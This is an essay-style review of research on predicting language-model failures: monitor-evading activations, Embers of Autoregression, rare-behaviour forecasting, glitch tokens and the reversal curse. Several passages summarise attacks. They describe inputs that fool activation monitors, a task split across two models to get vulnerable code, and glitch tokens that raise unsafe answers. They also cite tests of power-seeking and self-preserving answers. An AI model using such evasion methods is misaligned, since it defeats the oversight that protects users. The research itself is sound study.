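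Today's networks have several ways to produce the same behaviour. When Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled layers in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, the rest of the network typically restored about 70 per cent of the original output. Luke Bailey and colleagues crafted inputs that made a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless to monitors. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When the researchers retrained the monitor after each attack, they found new inputs that evaded it more than 70 times.

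However, Bailey's team was searching for disguises, and ordinary surprises have no attacker behind them. Their result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such monitors for security, but it is weaker evidence that researchers can't explain an accidental fault and look for the same fault elsewhere.

Model structure has also changed less abruptly than the objection suggests. Mamba is an architecture that replaces the usual attention mechanism with a running summary that the network updates at each token. Researchers showed that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, which let them apply existing methods after reworking them. If an explanation specifies internal steps, researchers can also check whether a new model performs them and discard the explanation if it doesn't. This guards against false confidence only if someone runs the check, and it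 doesn't provide a replacement explanation.

The objection is strongest for products that combine a model with other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede this: "Though models may think, only systems behave". In one experiment, Jones and colleagues got vulnerable code from two language models without breaking the restrictions of either. They gave the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model and the simple harmful parts to a weaker, less guarded one, so even a perfect explanation of the strong model's internals might have revealed nothing wrong.

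### Behaviour with no shortcut

The last sceptical argument would apply even if researchers understood the mechanism completely and correctly. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting for it to get there. Some systems may have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. This property is called computational irreducibility.

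A puzzle about whole numbers illustrates how an explanation can account for past results without making the next one easy to predict. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. Once you have seen a sequence, the rule explains every step, but nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps, so to find it for a new number you normally have to work through the sequence.

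The ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues believe that ecosystems are often irreducible. They note that ecologists can often explain a chain of events in hindsight, but that the explanation may not help them predict the next one. Some sceptics expect the same of advanced AI systems that interact with people and other software. They think developers can't reliably forecast what a model will do in a new situation by inspecting its internals, and have to put it in that situation and watch.

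Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible in this way, and the case rests largely on the analogy with living things. Even a system with no general shortcut may have shortcuts for particular questions. In the number puzzle, a power of two reaches 1 by halving alone, so 1,024 ($2^{10}$) takes exactly 10 steps. Similarly, the claim that a chatbot will misspell every name of four or more tokens is a proposed shortcut for those names, and anyone can test it.

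Unlike ecologists, developers can also copy the system and run it in a test environment before release. Even if a model were irreducible, they could learn how it behaves in any situation they thought to try. But they could not try every situation, or run a model they had not yet trained.

Irreducibility would not rule out coarser forecasts either. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and ecologists can roughly predict which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. A sceptic who accepts the irreducibility argument could still hope to forecast how often models will surprise people, as software engineers forecast how often defects will occur. But the sceptic would not expect explanations of past surprises to identify the next one.

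## The case for predicting from training conditions instead of internals

Some researchers agree that people can forecast surprises but look for evidence outside the network. They reason from what developers trained a model to do and on what text, or they measure its behaviour and extrapolate. They hope to predict what models will do much as an insurer can estimate next year's house fires without studying combustion. In Hempel's terms, they are trying to supply the missing general laws.

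### Reasoning from next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows its method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, while scrub jays rely much less on stored seeds. A biologist could therefore predict, without examining either bird's brain, that nutcrackers have better spatial memories, and they do. McCoy and colleagues similarly asked what problem training makes a language model solve, and what habits this would leave behind.

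The main problem is to predict the next word of Internet text, which is also called autoregression. For any input, the model has to estimate which output is most probable. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a proposed output. The second is how common that output is in text generally. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, so wrong answers keep a little probability, and a common wrong answer can end up more probable than the right one.

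One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence saying that some people's "names were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the first factor at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", but that "changed" is 20 times as common in such a sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model picks "changed".

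From this analysis the researchers predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer was an improbable string, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In most of the tasks, the probable answers were sentences from a news site, and the improbable ones were similar sentences with some words replaced and the order shuffled. GPT-4 scored as follows:

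| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. They tested GPT-4 on messages encoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded at least half of the messages with a shift of 1, 3 or 13, the three most common shifts online, and fewer than 3 per cent at any other shift. It scored 82 per cent with a shift of one and 2 per cent with a shift of two, although the two tasks are about equally difficult.

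Sorting provided a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent when sorting alphabetically and 32 per cent when sorting in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, so the theory implied there should be no gap, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule, not that the network actually calculates them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes their work as computational-level analysis, a term from cognitive science for studying the problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes to solve it.

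This comes close to predicting a new kind of failure in large models, since few people would think to check whether a cipher is harder to decode when the message is odd. But the models already existed, and readers have to trust that the predictions came before the results. Also, rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the public sample of web text that the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents. Anyone who forecasts from training data needs to know what the data contained, and outsiders usually have to guess.

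### Whether the pattern survived reasoning models

The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models from four companies. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, none of which it decoded, and Claude 3 on forming acronyms. GPT-4 scored higher on ciphers when asked to work step by step, but it still did better on common shifts and probable answers.

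OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, a year after the predictions appeared, provided a cleaner test. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out intermediate steps before answering and rewarded it for solving problems. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still fell from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable.

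The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy, so they made harder ones. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Part of the extra difficulty of rare tasks also showed in how much text o1 wrote before answering. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, but it wrote far more text when using second letters.

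These results support the original forecast, though the theory had become harder to refute. The paper's introduction gives reasons why o1 might lose the old weaknesses or keep them. Afterwards, the researchers counted both its improvement and its remaining sensitivity as consistent with their approach, since o1 had probably been trained on both reasoning and next-word prediction. This raises Popper's question of what result would have counted against the approach. The researchers conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a model received. That is sensible advice, but a forecaster would still need to know how much weight to give each kind.

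There is little evidence from later models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed all five attempts to encode a nonsense string with a shift of three. Four failed because it swapped two neighbouring letters, although the intermediate steps were correct. This fits the pattern, but it comes from a single query. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that better prompts improved cipher decoding most at the less common shifts. That would be expected if rare shifts still caused the most trouble, but the models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o.

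The forecast has a good record for models from 2023 and 2024, but the o1 study appears to be the latest direct test. Models have improved enormously since, so the forecast's record for 2026 models is unknown. Models that can run code may not have the problem at all. McCoy and colleagues informally found that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better. They argue that their approach should lead people to expect this, because a program that shifts letters works the same way whatever the letters spell.

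### Extrapolating from a small sample

A forecaster can also make predictions without any theory of training. Suppose every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing some harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but 100,000 queries after release have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such answer. A test that finds no harmful answers is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour won't occur after release.

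Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same small test. They measure the probability $p$ that each query produces the behaviour, rather than recording whether it did so once. To do this, they either sample many answers or read the probability of a particular answer from the model's output. Most queries have a tiny $p$, but a few have a much larger one and account for most of the risk, so the researchers try to forecast the largest values among many more queries.

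For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, after first converting each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

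A higher $p$ gives a higher score. If the assumption holds, then among high scores the share of queries above a given score, $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, set $S$ equal to $1/n$ and solve:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore adds the same amount to the score. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it.

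In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two are forecasts:

| One query in | Has a $p$ of at least | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | −0.14 |

The score rises by 0.69 from the first row to the second, so the forecaster adds 0.69 twice more and converts the results back into probabilities. The worst query in the test produced the behaviour one time in a hundred, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce it about a third of the time.

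Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, with queries another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close. A factor of ten is generous, since a forecast of 3 per cent would count as close whether the true value was 0.3 or 30 per cent. Some forecasts missed by much more, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

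They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points.

No one needs to know why a query works to do any of this. But someone has to specify the behaviour first and be able to recognise it in the output, so a team that tested only for chemical instructions would learn nothing about behaviour involving misspelled town names.

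It also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same pool, but acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users find new uses for models. Their largest simulated releases also had far fewer queries than the billions a popular model receives in a day. Other outside forecasters examine fine-tuning data for signs of trouble before training starts.

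### What knowledge of the mechanism could add

Defenders of internal explanation can reply that a link between training conditions and behaviour may stop holding when the training method changes. Someone who knew the mechanism, and not only the correlation, could tell in advance when to expect this.

The o1 results show how it might help to know where in a model's processing a preference arises. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's preference for probable answers could arise as it writes each piece of text, or as it chooses between lines of reasoning, if an ordinary-looking answer seems more plausible. Suppose a developer gives the model a program that decodes ciphers. If the preference arises only in writing, the program should largely remove it. If it arises in choosing, the model might still reject the program's correct answer because it looks odd. A developer who knew which was true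 could predict the result before building anything. Outsiders can't easily find out because OpenAI hides o1's intermediate text.

Li and colleagues' experiment with strings of parentheses supports the defenders more firmly. The training data alone could not have shown which rule each network would apply to unfamiliar strings, but attention heads inside the networks helped predict it. However, some of those heads interfered with the rule they predicted, so the defenders' reply holds only when researchers have identified the mechanism correctly.

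A dispute about reasoning models shows how quickly a known failure can become outdated. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that the accuracy of such models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that a quirk of training had caused the failures and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have them. Bubeck is defending his employer's products, and the article cites no independent retest. If he is right, predictions extrapolated from the old models would have been wrong about the new ones, but the cause would have been in the training, where outside forecasters recommend looking.

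### Four questions that divide the three views

Optimists, sceptics and outside forecasters could accept every result described so far and still disagree about what to expect next. Their disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Do explanations find further cases of the same failure? Optimists expect them to, on new inputs and in new models. Sceptics may grant the new inputs but doubt that an explanation will survive a change of model. Outside forecasters expect it to survive if it concerns something the models share, such as their training text.
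2. Do explanations reach new kinds of failure? Optimists need this to happen at least sometimes, and sceptics think it will be rare or a matter of luck. Outside forecasters would look for new kinds by asking what a training method rewards, as McCoy and colleagues did.
3. Do readings of a model's internals add anything to reading the training data, or the transcript of what the model was asked and what it wrote? Many optimists are counting on it. Outside forecasters suspect that the cheaper sources contain most of the useful information.
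4. Are surprises becoming rarer? Optimists predict that they will, as explanations accumulate. Sceptics expect new models to keep producing them, and an outside forecaster would expect the answer to depend on how much developers change their training methods from one model to the next.

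## Glitch tokens and the search for them in new models

Glitch tokens are the best evidence that explaining a failure can help people find more cases of it. Researchers found them by accident in 2023. By 2024, other researchers could identify most of a model's glitch tokens before prompting it.

### An accident with token clusters

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe sorting the embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters and looking for the token nearest the centre of each. They expected tokens typical of each cluster, but the same few strange strings kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp",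 it answered "distribute".

They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the few thousand doubtful cases to ChatGPT. That left 374 problem tokens. They classed 241 as "merely confused", because ChatGPT was only completing a fragment, such as turning "bsite" into "website". They classed the other 133 as "truly weird". When asked to repeat such tokens, the GPT-3 model produced the reply "You are a banana" in one case, and insults or claims that it couldn't hear in others.

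Their explanation starts with the tokenizer, which developers build separately, using its own sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A string that is common in the sample can therefore get its own token even if the model's training text hardly contains it. Many of the odd strings seemed to come from Reddit threads, the logs of online games or the back ends of shopping sites, and a more carefully chosen training set might well have left such text out. The model would then have had little chance to learn how to handle those strings.

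Rumbelow and Watkins called this "a possible, partial explanation". They could not explain well why the tokens sat so close to the centre of all the embeddings, and an earlier guess, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, was wrong. At this stage a sceptic could fairly have said that the explanation fitted the known cases because it was based on them. But it also made the testable prediction that rarely trained tokens, including ones that look ordinary, should fail in other models.

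### The marks that training leaves

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) worked out what under-training should do to a network's weights. A model looks up a token's input vector when it reads the token, and uses the token's output vector to score it as a possible next token. Some models use the same vector for both.

Training on a passage adjusts the input vectors of the tokens in that passage and no others. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The vector of a token that never appears therefore only shrinks. If each step removes a fraction $\delta$ of its length, then after $T$ steps

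$$\|e_T\| = (1-\delta)^T \, \|e_0\|$$

With invented but plausible values of $\delta = 0.00001$ and $T = 500{,}000$, the vector keeps less than 1 per cent of its original length. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting length, which is typically small. A short input vector is therefore a sign that the model has rarely seen the token.

Output vectors behave differently, because every training step affects all of them. Let $h$ be the activations in the network's last layer and $w_i$ the output vector of token $i$. The model scores the token by $w_i \cdot h$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. In the simplest form of training, each step then changes the vector by

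$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ was the correct next token and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so every change pushes its vector away from $h$. All such tokens receive much the same pushes and end up pointing in much the same direction.

To find that direction, Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens they already know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later. Calling the average $u$, they compute the cosine distance of every other token from it:

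$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

The distance is 0 for a vector that points the same way as $u$, 1 for one at right angles to it and 2 for one that points the opposite way. The tokens with the smallest distances are the main candidates. Land and Bartolo use this measure for models whose input and output vectors are the same. For other models, they use the length of the input vector.

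They then check the suspects by prompting, taking the top 2 per cent and leaving out tokens that can't be properly tested, such as those containing only part of a character. They put each remaining suspect into three repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce almost any normal token. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly in trial after trial. A token counts as a confirmed failure if the model gives it a probability below 1 per cent in all three.

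Because Land and Bartolo knew the mechanism, they could also tell when a clue would stop working. The developers of OLMo, a language model with public training data, applied no weight decay to the first version, so the length of its input vectors was a poor guide to unseen tokens, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output vectors. Version 1.7 was trained with weight decay, which shrank the vectors of unseen tokens almost to zero. Rumbelow and Watkins's discarded guess about small embeddings would have worked well on that model. In this case, internal explanation had the advantage that its defenders claim over extrapolating from a correlation.

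### How well the ranking works

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with how often each token appeared in it. The two matched closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also ran the prompting check on all 49,575 testable tokens, which shows what a search limited to the top 2 per cent would miss.

| OLMo v1.7 tokens | Number | Failed the check | Failure rate |
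|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by the indicator | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All the others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.033% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

The top 2 per cent contained 175 of the 191 failures, a recall of about 92 per cent. A token in that group was about 535 times as likely to fail as a token outside it:

$$\frac{175/993}{16/48{,}582} \approx 535$$

The ranking is less reliable for any one token, since 818 of the 993 suspected glitch tokens passed the check. None of these false alarms were among the tokens with the shortest vectors. The check is also strict about what counts as a glitch, and Land and Bartolo say that some tokens that pass can still cause errors in ordinary use.

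The method revealed failing tokens in all two dozen models tested, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. This was a search for unseen failures in models that were already trained. In principle, a developer could predict such failures before training begins by counting how often each token occurs in the training text.

The theory also worked on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't read. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer with several open models, so suspect tokens found in those models were candidates for OpenAI's too. Land and Bartolo asked OpenAI's models to reformat a list of "passwords" containing these tokens without changing the passwords, and all the models older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong.

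For Claude 2, the researchers had only a published tokenizer. They looked for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, because byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge. For example, "CandidateFaciNum" is left over from "iCandidateFaciNum", and the tokenizer never uses the shorter token for text containing the longer string. Some of these leftovers confused Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer. The researchers predicted the same failure in another model, which is the second grade of prediction, without access to the model's internals.

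### Same tokenizer, different training text

If under-training causes glitch tokens, a model should have more of them when its training text is unlike the text used to build its tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text provide a natural experiment.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed failures among suspects tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
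| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 of 993 |

(Land and Bartolo's counts for OLMo vary between 175 and 179, depending on the indicator.)

Phi-2 and GPT-J were developed independently of GPT-2 but reused its tokenizer, and their training text probably differed more from the text used to build that tokenizer than GPT-2's did. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in both models but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer and model on the same dataset, and the model has very few glitch tokens. OLMo's developers used the same tokenizer with different training data, and OLMo has 178.

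Size can't easily explain the gap between OLMo and Pythia, since each has about 7 billion weights. But their developers applied weight decay differently, and Land and Bartolo think weight decay may affect how badly a rare token turns out. The comparison therefore isn't a controlled experiment, but the results differ in the direction the theory implies, by a factor of more than ten.

A later paper, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a controlled test by changing only how the text is split into tokens. In one example, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts. Replacing the glitch token with several normal tokens that spell the same string leads the model to give the relevant answer. Across ten models, such substitutions repaired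 85 per cent of glitch tokens on average. Since the wording and the weights stayed the same, the token itself must have been causing most of these failures.

Under-training may not fully explain glitch tokens, however. If it did, almost any alternative spelling made of well-learned pieces should fix them. Tang and colleagues repaired 85 per cent by searching for the best spelling of each token. When they instead split each token into single characters or bytes, they repaired at most 54 per cent in the three models they tried. Models can evidently mishandle an unusual spelling even when all of its parts are well learned.

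### Why the failures are still there in 2026

Tang and colleagues tested every token in their ten models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Li, Liu and colleagues had introduced these three tests in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). If a model failed any of them, the token counted as a glitch token.

| Model | Model card dated | Failed at least one test | Failed to repeat the token |
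|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 17.17% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | 12.38% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 13.75% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 11.86% | 6.8% |

These figures are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests are easier to fail. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 failures in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues found 11,733 tokens that its successor, with a vocabulary of the same size, could not repeat. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious tokens and counted a failure only when the model gave the token almost no probability, even after many examples. Tang and colleagues asked the model only once to repeat each token and required an exact match.

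The wider definition probably also includes weaknesses that have little to do with the tokenizer. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one fails on about 6,100 more tokens. But the table uses the same tests for every model, and it shows no sign that the problem is going away, since the 2026 models do about as well as the larger Llama model from 2024.

Glitch tokens have lasted this long, despite a known cause and a published method for finding them, partly because they are hard to remove. Tang and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which is to delete the merge rules that create them. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer has to form it on the way to "Infrastructure", which is a normal one. Without the rule, "Infrastructure" breaks into three pieces and the model fails on it. Deleting all such rules repaired 41 per cent of Qwen's glitch tokens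 but damaged 6.5 per cent of its normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the total share of bad tokens rose from 11.86 to 12.74 per cent.

Developers also inherit problems by reusing tokenizers. Meta and Alibaba extended OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer to build their own, so Llama 3 and Qwen have many of its under-trained tokens as well as new ones. Land and Bartolo found that Qwen's new ones include Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text.

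A single document can create a bad token. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to one file that used dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. A set of Swiss German tokens came from one list of solutions to a word game.

Replacing a trained model's tokenizer would mean retraining at least part of the model, and few users will ever type "rastructure" on its own, so developers may reasonably prefer to patch the cases that people notice. ChatGPT appeared to have been patched within days of Rumbelow and Watkins's post. Tang and colleagues' repair is more thorough, but developers have to rebuild its table of substitutions whenever the model's weights or tokenizer change. Rebuilding it takes up to about two hours on eight high-end processors, which is practical, but it doesn't prevent the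 next model from having its own glitch tokens.

Land and Bartolo recommend that developers of new models build the tokenizer from text that represents the training data, prepare both in the same way, and look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. The result for GPT-NeoX suggests that this would remove most of the worst cases. Some developers responded to particular findings. Google's Gemma team, for instance, released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported that its tokenizer could never produce certain special tokens. But the counts from 2026 suggest that the broader advice either hasn't spread widely or hasn't been enough, and they can't show which.

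### What the model will say

The theory identifies which tokens are likely to fail, but gives almost no indication of how a model will respond to them. Rumbelow and Watkins found that ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", and a couple of weeks later as "406". Later still, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. GPT-3 sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even with randomness turned off. In Li, Liu and colleagues' example, an OpenAI model correctly explained what the game studio Nitrome was, but started talking about curry when removing a space turned part of the question into the token "TheNitrome".

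Li, Liu and colleagues collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models and sorted the responses into five types, of which misspellings and random characters were the most common. Three of the researchers sorted the responses separately before agreeing on shared categories, so the types describe responses already observed. Someone could guess from the frequencies that the next glitch token will probably produce a misspelling, but the theory would not have led anyone to expect the curry.

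This matters most when the output could do harm. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of them. After the repair, the figure fell to 6.1 per cent. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings matched those of human judges 93 per cent of the time. Land and Bartolo, citing earlier work on attacks, had warned in 2024 that such tokens might help people get around a model's restrictions. Their warning was useful, but a developer could not have used it to predict which requests would get through.

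### Other failures that begin with the tokenizer

Finding a new kind of failure by studying tokenizers is a harder test. The closest case involves the tokens that Land and Bartolo left out because they contain only part of a character. Computers store many characters, including most in non-Latin scripts, as several bytes, and byte-pair encoding can split a character between those bytes. Eugene Jang and colleagues reported in 2025 that "improbable bigrams", unlikely pairs of these incomplete tokens, expose a further weakness in models. Tang and colleagues cite the work among evidence that some models tolerate, or even benefit from, different ways of splitting the same text.

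Improbable bigrams extend the original explanation, and tokenizer research deserves credit for finding this new kind of failure. A method that ranks tokens one at a time isn't designed to find a fault in a pair, so finding it required rethinking what tokenizers do to text. But the new failure is closely related to the old one, since in both cases the model receives an input that its training hardly prepared it for. Land and Bartolo had also already pointed out that incomplete tokens could make a model's output impossible to decode.

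Letter counting is a less convincing success. Chatbots are known for miscounting letters in everyday words, such as the r's in "strawberry". Tokenization suggests an obvious reason, which is that a model reads tokens instead of letters and so has to have learned how each token is spelled. But this explanation is different from under-training, which concerns rare tokens and gives no reason to expect trouble with a common word like "strawberry". Land and Bartolo's method also tests only whether a model can reproduce a token.

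Tang and colleagues' results show how the two problems overlap. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the character-counting test. The models counted correctly for at least 80 per cent of their vocabularies, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the errors depend largely on the particular token rather than simply on a general inability to count. But their test covers only the length of a single token, and a model could pass it and still miscount how many times a letter appears in a longer word. It is easy to say in hindsight that anyone who knew how tokenizers worked could have guessed that spelling would be a weak point.

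A more recent surprise shows how easily people can stretch an established explanation to cover something else. Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in current models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing user reports. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, which a glitch token can cause, but so can other faults. The Opus 5 report is a forum post by a user called Hruss, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026). When triggered by the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash, Opus 5 often wrote what looked like the rest of the user's message, as though its task were to continue an unfinished document.

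*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) measures a closely related effect. When sent only three hyphens, with no developer instructions, Opus 5 sometimes wrote an entire short story. Ten identical requests produced responses of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. Two number signs, which mark a heading in the formatting language Markdown, had the same effect, but two hyphens, which have no such function, did not, and neither did the HTML code for a dividing line. A short instruction saying that the model was chatting with a user stopped the behaviour in all 24 trials.

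This is weak evidence, because the blogger had Claude itself run the tests and draft the analysis, and nobody checked the tokenizer. But three hyphens and two number signs are among the most common strings in web pages and code, so they should be among the safest inputs according to the theory of under-training. If the measurements are right, these marks appeared so often at the top of documents in the training data that the model treated a nearly empty message as the start of a document. Someone who used Land and Bartolo's method to search Opus 5 for strange behaviour would have had no reason to try these strings.

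## What causes the reversal curse

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the reversal curse, some of which conflict. By contrast, the people who discovered glitch tokens suggested a cause straight away, and later tests mostly supported it.

### Right in one direction, wrong in the other

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented people so that no model could have read about them. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name before the description and 30 that gave the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions, using wording it had not seen.

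| Order in the training text | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match and so penalised descriptions more than names. The zeros are more surprising, because when the training text had given the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the other facts, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that facts can be reversed, did not help either.

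The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79 per cent of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied in the other direction, so the gap is larger than the two percentages suggest. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, but Llama-1 models without that training showed the same pattern.

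The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training. When the researchers instead put a fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

### Whether anyone had given a warning

A month earlier, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had estimated how much individual training passages contributed to the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when they swapped the order of its key phrases. In one test, where a model had to translate English into Chinese, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence score of 0.116. With the Chinese first, the same passage scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text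 alone.

They also suggested a mechanism. A network's lower layers begin processing the words it has read, and its upper layers work out the details of the next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" therefore changes how the lower layers represent Washington. But to answer "Who was the first President?", the model has to produce his name from the upper layers, which have separate weights.

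Evidence for predicting the reversal curse was available in August 2023, but nobody seems to have predicted it. Berglund and colleagues write that the results from Grosse and colleagues "would predict" that a model trained on a fact in one direction would not generalise to the other. But they wrote this after finding the failure themselves, and two of them had come across it while working on an earlier paper. Grosse and colleagues made no such forecast, and cautioned that their method measures only small changes around a model's final weights, so models might still learn to generalise across word order in ways the method would not detect.

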